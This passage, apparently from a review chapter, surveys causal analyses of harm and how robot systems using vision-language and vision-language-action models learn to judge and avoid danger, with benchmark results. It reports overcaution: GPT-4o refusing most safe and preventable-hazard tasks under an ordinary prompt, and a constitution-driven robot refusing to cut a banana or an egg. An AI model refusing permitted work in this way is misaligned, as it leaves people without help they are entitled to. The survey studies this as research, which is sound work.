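The solution Richens and colleagues propose is to subtract the harm from the utility:

$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

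Here $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. They prove that maximising the average of $V$ never causes needless harm, provided the causal model is correct.

Avoiding harm differs from general caution. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which should return $100 on average with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. An assistant that avoids harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the clever trade once $\lambda$,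 the weight it gives to harm, is above about 12. The variance-penalising assistant goes wrong because it can't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to a model, based on clinical trials, of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that worked best on average, a lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%.

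### What has to come from outside the scene

To use the formula, a robot needs a causal model, a measure of what is good for the person affected, and a default action, none of which it can see in the kitchen.

The causal model has to predict what would have happened to this particular toddler if the knives had stayed on the counter. A robot that has tapped and grasped many objects can predict what usually follows an action, but that isn't enough to judge harm, because the two treatments have the same usual effect and still differ in harm. When the model is uncertain, the robot can still calculate an upper limit on the harm, which would be 0.2 for treatment 2. The uncertainty is small in many kitchen accidents, because it is fairly obvious that the oil would have stayed in the pan if nobody had knocked the handle.

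Whether something is harmful depends on the utility of the person affected, who often isn't the teacher, and someone has to decide whose view of what is good for that person to use. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) mention a parent who refuses a child ice cream, where the parent's view may be a better guide than the child's.

The default can change whether an action counts as harmful. Suppose someone leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies. For a passer-by with no duty to help, the natural default is no treatment, which is what the passer-by did, so the harm is 0. For a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1. Half of untreated patients die and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of these, so the expected harm of leaving a patient untreated is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

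Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They consider the question "was this harmful?" ambiguous until the context supplies a comparison. The philosopher Alastair Norcross goes further and rejects statements like "this act harms her" in favour of statements that compare the act with a particular alternative. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends saying simply that an act harms someone. But even if Eggleston is right, a robot that uses this formula still needs a default.

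Choosing a robot's default means deciding what the robot is responsible for. Suppose a toddler walks towards the knife drawer while the robot is washing up. Carrying on with the washing up counts as doing harm only if the robot's default is to step in. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem in *Designing robots that do no harm*, mainly for robots in healthcare. They explain that the medical principle "do no harm" traditionally forbids causing harm more strictly than allowing it, so designers have to decide how far a robot's responsibility extends and which harms count. They also argue that a person may generally hand a task to an autonomous robot only if they can reasonably expect the robot to respect that person's obligations. By that standard, a robot minding a toddler should step in by default, as a responsible babysitter would.

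In some cases, a robot must also choose which later events to include when it calculates harm. Suppose a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from stealing $2. Intuitively, the first thief harmed Bob. Now suppose a torturer is about to kill Bob slowly, and someone who can't stop the torturer shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Many people would not call this harm. Richens and colleagues show that both stories have the same causal structure, in which an action that is bad in itself prevents something worse. To match people's intuitions, they leave out the second thief's response when they calculate the harm of the theft, but include the torturer's response when they calculate the harm of the shooting. Even a perfect causal model of both events would not be enough for a robot to determine which calculation to use.

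### A rival analysis

Beckers and colleagues wanted a definition that doesn't require anyone to select effects by hand. They replace the default action with a default utility, roughly the level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if

1. the person ends up below the default utility, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

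For "caused", they use a definition by Halpern that lets us change the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack did no harm under the simple comparison. Under Halpern's definition, we may keep fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack was harmful.

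The default utility can reflect customs. A waiter is worse off without a tip in any country, but Beckers and colleagues think it makes sense to say that the customer harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, and not in European countries where nobody expects one.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend the definition to amounts of harm and reconsider the two treatments. They set the default utility to that of a patient who recovers, and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 causes all the deaths that follow it, so it harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 is also followed by death in 20% of patients, but treatment 2 would have saved 80% of these, so treatment 1 harms 16%. Half of untreated patients die, and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of them, so leaving everyone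 untreated would harm 46%.

| Share of patients harmed | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 0 | 46% |

Beckers and colleagues object mainly to the zero for "no treatment", which seems to imply that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the zero means only that an action is no worse than itself, and that we can choose a different default when judging the doctor. They also think the 16% conflicts with how people talk about medicines. If treatment 1 fails a patient whom treatment 2 would have saved, we normally call treatment 1 less effective for that patient, not harmful. They accept that comparing with the best alternative may be appropriate when a doctor can tell in advance how each patient will respond.

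Richens and colleagues also offer a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning and an officer on the bank has a duty to help if possible. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper kills the soldier. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. If we then imagine a rescue attempt, neither sniper shoots and the soldier lives, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death and as harmful. But a rescue attempt would really have made the first sniper shoot. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. Their answer seems better here, while Beckers and colleagues deal more naturally with Batman's heart attack.

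A kitchen robot could easily face a case where the two accounts lead to different judgments. Suppose it hands a parent a worn oven glove when there is a good one in the drawer, and the parent gets a mild burn. With no glove, the burn would have been severe. The robot did no harm compared with handing over nothing, but if the parent could expect to stay unburned, it did harm by choosing the wrong glove. If the parent complains that the robot hurt them, the robot has to work out that they are comparing the worn glove with the good one.

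People's judgements of harm also depend on how they perceive risk. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident. If a death counts as bad enough, the slower speed minimises expected harm, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues suggest replacing each probability with a weight, which may be zero for a small, familiar risk and much too high for a small risk that is new and frightening. A robot that learned "dangerous" from someone who weighs risks this way might ignore the risk of falling on the stairs and exaggerate the risk of using a new pressure cooker.

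### Verbs that describe a kind of harm

Another way to make "harmful" easier for a machine is to break it down into particular harms. Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, start with verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". They call these thick harm verbs because each one conveys both how the damage happens and that it is bad. They propose that analysts, with help from language models, list the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a machine would have to track for each verb.

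For "puncture", the list might include a pointed object, enough force to drive it in, and a surface that gives way, such as skin. "Poison" involves a substance, a dose, a way into the body, and the body's size, which is why a dishwasher tablet is more dangerous to a toddler than to an adult. A robot could check many of these conditions with its sensors or look them up. The lists could supply features that the reward-learning methods would otherwise lack. People can also read the lists and notice what is missing, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

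However, a nurse who gives a vaccine also punctures skin, and as with the surgeon's cut, the list can't show whether this is harmful overall. The list of physical mechanisms also helps little with harm by omission, such as a doctor's failure to treat a patient. Philosophers dispute whether any descriptive list could fully capture a thick word, but even an incomplete list of ways to get hurt would be useful to a robot in a kitchen.

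### When people disagree about harm

So far we have assumed that people agree on what is harmful and the robot only has to learn it. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much people disagree. They had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 (completely harmless) to 100. To find borderline cases, they took 5,692 existing requests, had a language model write 11 versions of each, from innocent to clearly harmful, and selected mostly from the middle of that range. For example, people disagreed about a request asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

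The content of the requests explained the most variation in the ratings, about 27%. Requests involving children, self-harm or crime received higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm. People's backgrounds and values alone explained only about 2%, and including combinations of traits raised this to 7%. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

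Knowing how a person had rated other requests was much more useful. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 requests and had it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. The last column shows how far the predictions were from the real ratings on average:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 |
| Everyone's average ratings | 25.4 |
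| No ratings | 26.3 |
| Random guessing | 38.6 |

Average ratings were therefore hardly better than no ratings. WildGuard, a model that classifies requests as safe or harmful, had an average error of 40.3 points when the researchers used its yes-or-no verdicts, slightly worse than random guessing. This is partly because a yes-or-no verdict can only count as 0 or 100 on this scale. When they used WildGuard's probabilities instead, the error fell to 36.4.

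Training on a single label hides this kind of disagreement. If three parents rate something 10, 20 and 90, the average of 40 matches none of their views, and a majority vote labels it harmless and ignores the third parent. It would be better to store each person's ratings separately, but a rating alone doesn't explain why people disagree. The parents may have different beliefs about what would happen, compare it with different defaults, or disagree about what is good for the child. The robot should respond differently in each case. A parent who doesn't know the risks, like the grandparent with the dishwasher tablets, needs information. A parent who accepts a few bruises so that a child can learn to climb may already know the risks, and the robot should probably respect that choice.

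People may disagree less in a kitchen than the study suggests, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose controversial requests. They also studied text rather than physical scenes, and all the raters lived in one country.

People also call things harmful for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images and analysed their 5,372 comments. Some comments went beyond what the image showed, such as one saying that a child hanging from a rail could fall. Other people were disturbed by distorted faces, or by red paint that looked like blood. The instructions influenced which images people flagged, and people thought the images would be more harmful to others than to themselves. A classifier trained on such judgements might learn to detect distorted faces, and its designers would not notice from the labels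 alone.

### Whether anyone can see that something is wrong

An example in Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977) suggests that we can perceive value, which the argument so far has assumed we can't. You come round a corner and see some young people pour petrol on a cat and set it on fire. Harman points out that you can see this is wrong without having to work it out.

But Harman argues that moral observations differ from scientific ones. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the proton helps explain the observation because it helps explain the trail. To explain why you judged the burning of the cat to be wrong, it seems enough to mention the flames, the cat's pain and your own moral outlook, without assuming that the burning really was wrong.

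Nicholas Sturgeon gave perhaps the strongest reply in *Moral Explanations* (1985). He argued that if the act had not been wrong, it would have had to differ in some other way too, for example by causing no pain, and you would not have judged it wrong. So the act's wrongness does affect your judgment. If Sturgeon is correct, a robot that detected the right physical and psychological facts could track wrongness, but it would first have to learn which facts those are.

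In *Moral Perception* (2013), Robert Audi argues that we perceive that an act is wrong by perceiving the features that make it wrong, much as we see that someone is angry by seeing their face. He doesn't claim that wrongness has a look of its own, as red does, but he thinks the experience can include a sense that the act does not fit the situation. In *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), Pekka Väyrynen replies that there is a simpler explanation. On his account, we see the flames and the cat in the ordinary way, and a habitual step of thought, so fast that it feels like seeing, produces the moral judgement.

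These two accounts are difficult to tell apart by introspection, and a robot's designers may not need to distinguish them. On either account, the onlooker needs prior experience or moral training to respond this way, and a robot might acquire something similar. The onlooker can be wrong when an important fact is out of sight. If a film crew were burning a realistic dummy, you would have the same immediate reaction. Treatment 2 is even harder to judge, because two allergic patients may die of it in exactly the same way when only one of them would have survived the disease. No onlooker could see which of them the treatment had harmed.

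## How pretrained vision-language models apply "safe" and "dangerous"

Experience helps people recognise a dangerous scene at a glance. Many recent robots start with a substitute for that experience, a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. The training text includes a vast number of sentences in which people call things safe or dangerous. The joint model of 2012 had to build a classifier for every new attribute, but a VLM already has some representation of these words, so the teacher may not have to teach them at all.

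Knowing a word from text doesn't guarantee that the robot will behave well. A model might use "dangerous" correctly in a written answer but overlook a dangerous pan in a camera image. It might also recognise the danger in the image while the robot still knocks the pan over. Researchers have tested using the word in text, recognising an instance in view, and acting on it, and the results differ a lot.

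### From a phrase to a place to avoid

In the simplest systems, a person still says what the hazard is. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, describe a wheeled robot that can be told to avoid a workout area while it is driving. An exercise mat is flat, so ordinary mapping software treats it as free floor. The robot handles the instruction in five steps:

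1. A detector that accepts any phrase compares the person's commands with the current camera image and draws boxes around the regions that match.
2. Using the camera's depth readings, the software projects these boxes onto a map of the floor.
3. It adds the resulting area to the failure set, the set of places the robot must not enter. At the start, this set contains only obstacles such as walls.
4. It calculates from which positions and headings the robot could no longer be sure of staying out of the failure set, however well it steered.
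5. The robot's usual planner drives until the robot is about to enter one of these states, when a safety controller takes over.

Steps 1 to 3 amount to the update

$$\hat F_{t+1} = \hat F_t \cup \mathrm{proj}\big(\phi(o_t, \ell_{0:t})\big)$$

where $\hat F_t$ is the failure set at time $t$, $o_t$ is the image, $\ell_{0:t}$ is everything the person has said so far, and $\phi$ is the detector.

Step 4 is necessary because a moving robot needs room to turn. The software computes a value $V(s)$ for every state $s$, which is roughly the smallest distance from the failure set that the robot can guarantee from there on. The calculation assumes that the robot steers as well as possible while disturbances such as wheel slip push it in the worst direction. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot may be unable to avoid the forbidden area. The rule for steering is then

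$$\pi^*(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } V(s) \ge 0 \\ \arg\max_a \min_d \nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,a,d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is the usual planner, and $f$ describes how the robot moves when it takes action $a$ under disturbance $d$. The second line gives the action that increases $V$ fastest under the worst-case disturbance. In practice, the controller intervenes slightly before $V$ reaches zero to allow for delays.

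Santos and colleagues tested this in two simulated homes, one with a workout area and one with an expensive rug. They compared the full system with versions that lacked the safety controller, the language input or both. Only the full system kept off the workout mat and the rug. Without the safety controller, a planner that was given the forbidden area either collided with something or drove across the rug. The controller was in charge for 24% of the trip in one home and 62% in the other, so it did not act only in emergencies. It also needs time to respond to a new command, because it has to recalculate $V$, which took about three seconds in one test. When the command came too late, the robot entered the area and then left it as fast as it could.

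The size of the area the robot marked also depended on the command's wording. The robot marked 0.83 times the true area when the command mentioned the "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times the true area, which was most of the room, when it mentioned the "exercise station".

In this system, the user supplies the whole meaning of "unsafe". The detector only has to recognize a rug, and a rule set by the designers keeps the robot off whatever the user names. The robot cannot infer that wet paint on the floor would also be a problem. If the user said "that isn't safe", the detector would have to find a region of the image that matches the phrase.

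### Instructions that leave more to the model

People often say "be careful near the stairs" and leave the listener to decide what being careful involves. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use the language model GPT-4o to translate such instructions into fixed fields: the type of restriction, the object, a distance to keep, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. The robot finds the object with its camera and keeps a three-dimensional record of it. Before each movement, the robot simulates several possible futures and checks that at least one stays within the limits.

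For a vague instruction, the robot can comply either by keeping its distance or by slowing down. In simplified form, its safety margin is

$$l = \max\big(d - b,\ \min(v_{\max} - v,\ \omega_{\max} - \omega)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, $b$ is the distance to keep, and $v$ and $\omega$ are the robot's speed and turning speed. A negative margin means that the robot is breaking the rule. Suppose the model turns "be careful near the stairs" into a distance of 1 metre and a speed limit of 0.3 metres per second. A robot that drives straight ahead at 0.8 metres per second is fine 2 metres from the stairs, where the margin is 1. At half a metre, the margin is −0.5. If the robot slows to 0.2 metres per second, the margin rises to 0.1 and it may continue.

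Feng and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes, gardens and other places, with five runs for each instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Obeyed throughout | Obeyed and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near something | 93% | 90% |
| Several restrictions at once | 93% | 73% |
| Vague instructions and warnings | 100% | 60% |

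The last row covers only two instructions and ten runs. One of the instructions was only a remark, "Fruits can fall from the trees", from which the language model had to infer a restriction. The robot never broke the rules, but in four of the ten runs it didn't arrive in time, either because it had marked too large an area as forbidden or because the safety filter kept overriding the planner.

GPT-4o translated the instructions correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is a sensible way to fail. These results suggest that understanding the language is no longer the main difficulty.

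The user still says what to worry about, but the model now sets the distances and speeds that count as "careful". The designers let it turn instructions only into distances or speeds. "Be quiet around the bed", for example, can only make the robot slow down or stay away, so a robot that passed the bed slowly while playing a radio would still comply.

### Hazards that nobody points out

CORE, a system for robots in unfamiliar buildings, receives no specific warnings. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give it only general guidance, such as to behave safely in the context. A VLM looks at each camera image and lists safe and unsafe regions using four operators:

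- ON, for surfaces meant for travel, such as ON(floor).
- NEAR, for objects the robot could hit, such as NEAR(table).
- AROUND, for things that make their surroundings dangerous, such as AROUND(wet floor sign).
- BETWEEN, for things that close off an area together, such as a line of traffic cones.

A second model finds the named objects in the image. The software enlarges the outline of an AROUND object by a fixed margin, and fills in the space between BETWEEN objects. It then projects the safe and unsafe pixels onto a grid of floor cells 20 centimetres wide and counts how often each cell has looked safe:

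$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

A cell with 12 safe points and 20 unsafe ones gets 0.375, below the threshold of 0.5, so the robot treats it as unsafe.

The controller makes the smallest change to the planned movement that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -0.25\,h$$

where $h$ is the distance in metres to the edge of the safe area. At 1 metre from the edge, the robot may approach it at up to 0.25 metres per second, and at 20 centimetres only at 0.05. It can therefore come close to the edge but not cross it, as long as the map is right.

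Ravichandran and colleagues ran 12 simulated tasks five times each. In half of the tasks, the planner directed the robot somewhere unsuitable, such as through a line of cones or close to a working forklift. In the other half, the planned route was fine and the filter only had to leave it unchanged.

| System | Unsafe routes prevented | Safe routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
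| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Rules written by a language model before the trip | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The language model in the third row received the same explanation of the operators but wrote its rules without seeing the building. It produced generic rules, such as avoiding hazard signs, which prevented only the most obvious mistakes. General knowledge about danger helped little unless a model could apply it to a particular scene.

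The VLM can also miss a visible object. In one run, the image showed a wet floor sign, but the VLM listed only the floor, a bin and a table, and reported no hazards. It detected the sign in the other four runs of the same task. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs, and most failures came from misplacing objects or failing to detect them.

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate that the robot should stay out of unsafe areas on at least 90% of trips. This assumes that the model has at least a 75% chance of detecting any hazard each time it looks, and that the robot gets three looks before it arrives. But a model that misses a hazard once may well miss it again. If it always missed a quarter of the hazards and always noticed the rest, the guarantee would fall to 75%. A pan handle that sticks out could easily be among the hazards it always misses, because there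 is no sign next to it.

The VLM identifies hazards in view, but the designers' instructions specify what kinds to look for, including signs of danger, barriers and anything that deserves "a buffer of respect". To see how much the instructions contributed, the researchers replaced the explanation of when to use each operator with a short description. On 100 test images, the share of unsafe regions the VLM identified correctly fell from 85% to 80%, so most of the knowledge seems to have come from the model. The designers also decided what counted as a mistake in the tests, and they classed one short cut across grass as unsafe.

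### Hazards between two objects

CORE marks the same areas whatever the robot is doing. This suits a robot that only drives around, but a robot arm can create a hazard with whatever it is holding. It can safely carry a wooden cube over a laptop, but not a cup of coffee. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the VLM both the image and the task.

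The model first decides whether to refuse. Putting a metal cup in a microwave is dangerous whichever way the arm moves, and so is pouring soap into a mug that someone wants to drink from. If the task is acceptable, the model lists pairs of objects that should not come together in a certain way, for example

$$h = (\text{cup},\ \text{laptop},\ \text{spill hazard},\ \text{avoid above})$$

The other relations it can choose are below, inside, between and collision.

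To apply "avoid above", the software finds the laptop in the image, locates its surface in three dimensions and extends it upwards into a column. It blurs the column so that the density $\rho$ of hazard points decreases gradually towards the edge, and calculates

$$\Gamma(x) = 1 + \frac{\ln\big(\rho_{\text{ref}} / \rho(x)\big)}{\kappa}$$

where $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the density at the surface of the column and $\kappa$ sets how far its influence reaches. With $\kappa = 2$, a point with twice the surface density gets about 0.65, and a point with half of it gets about 1.35. Values below 1 are inside the hazard. The software checks the corners and sides of a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, so the cup has to clear the laptop completely. An obstacle-avoidance method then bends the arm's path around the column.

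In simulation, with GPT-4o as the VLM, the robot finished 81.4% of its tasks without entering a hazardous region, compared with 51.7% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. These averages include safe tasks, which obstacle avoidance always completed. On the three tasks with preventable hazards, the new system succeeded between 58% and 80% of the time, and obstacle avoidance between 0% and 10%. On a real arm, the new system carried the coffee around the laptop in all five attempts, while obstacle avoidance did so once.

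GPT-4o's refusals depended heavily on how the question was asked. Given the image and an ordinary written prompt, it refused every task it should have refused, but also 78 of 93 tasks in which the hazard was preventable and 49 of 90 that were safe. When it had to choose from a set of predefined functions, one for refusing and others for the spatial relations, it still refused all the dangerous tasks but none of the others. So the model could distinguish these cases, even though its answers to the ordinary prompt did not show it.

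A preliminary comparison included more recent models. Their F1 scores are on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | F1 for hazards, ordinary prompt | F1, predefined functions | Wrongly refused, ordinary prompt | Wrongly refused, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 86.2 | 79.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 86.6 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini ER 2 | 91.1 | 73.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 0% | 1.6% |
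| GPT-6 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 0% | 0% |

The newer models rarely over-refused, with or without the functions. The functions helped most models find hazards but made both Gemini models worse, so no format suits every model. The best scores are high, but all the robot experiments used tidy tabletops with one obvious hazard at a time.

The four systems divide the work of defining "unsafe" differently:

| System | The user supplies | The pretrained model supplies | The designers supply |
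|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | The thing to avoid | Where it is in the image | The rule that the robot must not enter the area |
| Feng and colleagues | What to be careful about | Distances and speeds | The available kinds of restriction |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Nothing specific | Which things in view are hazardous | The kinds of hazard and the four operators |
| Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | The task | Whether to refuse, and which pairs of objects are hazardous | The spatial relations, and the option to refuse |

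Each system relies more on the model than the one before. The model learned its judgements from text and photographs produced by many people, and the person in the kitchen may disagree with them. For example, coffee is no threat to the laptop if it is broken and about to be thrown away, but someone would have to tell the robot that.

All four systems also treat safety as a limit on the robot's own movements. If one of them recognised the pan handle as a hazard, it could keep the robot or its cargo away from the stove, but it would not turn the handle inwards, as the teacher wanted. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues also note that their relations can't express hazards that grow over time or depend on earlier events, such as a pan left on the heat for too long.

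### Rules written from accidents

Designers can also give a robot written rules, known as a constitution. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write longer constitutions from examples and built a set of test questions called ASIMOV.

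Many of the examples began as ordinary photographs from homes and offices. A VLM suggested how to make each scene more hazardous, for instance by adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The VLM then invented several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, grasping the chainsaw to cut a table leg might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing the dining table. Other examples came from US hospital records of injuries. A model took a short note, such as one about a man who stepped on a nail, and wrote a scene from the injured person's point of view, followed by actions that would make the injury more or less likely. To make some questions harder, a model added a detail that should reverse the answer.

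Models taking the test judge whether an instruction is "undesirable", which is broader than "unsafe". People voted on the correct answers for about half of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of the questions and was later tested on them, which may have made them easier for it. The researchers therefore also collected some photographs by hand. With these, an instruction such as "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what the photograph shows.

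The photographs were also used to generate rules, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being" from the chainsaw picture. A model merged thousands of these rules into constitutions, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with an earlier one. It then looked for situations in which following a rule would be wrong and rewrote the rule to cover them. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. This is reasonable, but it again leaves open what the harm is compared with.

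The best constitution agreed with the human answers 84.3% of the time, but this figure is an average of two quite different tests:

| Constitution | Normal | Told to swap good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

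In the second test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution. In normal use, the best constitution improved agreement by only about four points over having none. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the model without a constitution judged whether an instruction was undesirable, while the models with one judged whether it broke a rule. The best constitution was also picked from 339 using the same questions, so luck may account for part of its lead. It is about 300,000 characters long, so few owners of a household robot would read it. Amendments did not always help, and ten rounds of them lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

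The long constitution did much better when the prompt reversed good and bad. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this is because specific rules leave less to the model's own values. A model can correctly apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" even if its idea of "good" is reversed, because the rule contains no evaluative word, whereas applying a rule about what a good person would do depends entirely on that idea. Specific rules protect a robot against a model that misuses evaluative words, but only in situations the rule writers anticipated.

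Rules also need interpreting. During a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. The researchers regard whether an egg counts as one as a moral question that people disagree about.

### Knowing about dangers and seeing them

ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to these questions, tests knowledge of danger separately from perception of it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) again started from hospital records, but presented the accidents in text and in short generated videos. Five people labelled each item, and the researchers removed items on which the raters disagreed too much.

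One text describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options and judge how serious it would be. It then judges whether an action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would reduce the risk. The best models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) chose the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for the effect of an action on the risk and 66% for how serious the injury would be afterwards.

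With videos, accuracy in recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1, but only modestly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second in 56% of the videos. With errors of this size, a robot could recognise that a toddler reaching for a pan is in danger and still act too late.

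A third set of 164 images tested whether models take a particular robot's body into account. For example, a model might be told that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms, then asked to point to everything the robot can safely lift. The best model pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 75%. Whether an object is safe to lift depends on who is lifting it, and text written mostly by and for people contains little about robot grippers. Training can at least partly fix the problem. After training on 200 such examples, which showed the model how to check each object against the rule, a Gemini model made fewer mistakes than any of the others.

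These models are now old. Google DeepMind (2026) reports significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, in following safety instructions and monitoring the safety of people nearby. The results with GPT-6 and the coffee cup also suggest improvement. There is strong evidence that models can use "dangerous" correctly in text. They are getting better at recognising a danger in view, but success depends heavily on the model, the hazard and how the question is worded.

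How well a VLM recognizes danger also depends on how clearly the instruction states the hazard. In *HazardArena*, a test described below, a separate VLM had to judge whether a robot's task was unsafe. It caught 91.6% of the unsafe tasks when it read only the instruction and 24.2% when it saw only the image. The image-only rate was low partly because an image alone doesn't show what the robot is about to do. With both, the VLM caught 83.3% and raised fewer false alarms than with text alone (13.8% against 25%). An instruction such as "put the phone on the cooktop" names the hazard, but people at home often say "put it over there", and the robot has to see that "there" is a hot stove.

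### Acting on the judgement

In the systems described so far, a separate program keeps the robot's movements consistent with the model's judgement. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. A VLA is usually a VLM trained further on recorded demonstrations, so its knowledge about knives and babies might carry over to how it moves the robot's arm.

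*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that have nearly the same scene and required movements, except that one detail makes the second task dangerous. For instance, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop, or inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. In safety tests, a clumsy robot can often look safe because it fails at everything. Pairing the tasks solves this problem, because a robot that does the safe task but not the dangerous one is more likely to have noticed the difference.

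Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at these, they also got better at the dangerous versions, which they had never practised. The best model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation. The 33% understates the problem, because π0 reached the point where harm was imminent in 61% of the dangerous tasks, whether or not it then completed the last step.

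They repeated the test with π0 on a real arm, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for the baby. Each figure is the percentage of 100 trials or more in which the robot completed the task:

| Task | Safe version | Dangerous version | Safe version, after refusal training | Dangerous version, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
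| Discard a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discard valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

For refusal training, the researchers added an equal number of examples in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, moves towards the objects and then returns to its starting position. This nearly eliminated the dangerous behaviour without making the robot less useful. But the same software generated both the refusals and the test tasks, so the result doesn't show how the robot would respond to an unfamiliar kind of hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs that look and sound alike, including the one with the baby. The robot may have learned which combinations of words and objects to refuse, much as a classifier can learn proxy features for "safe".

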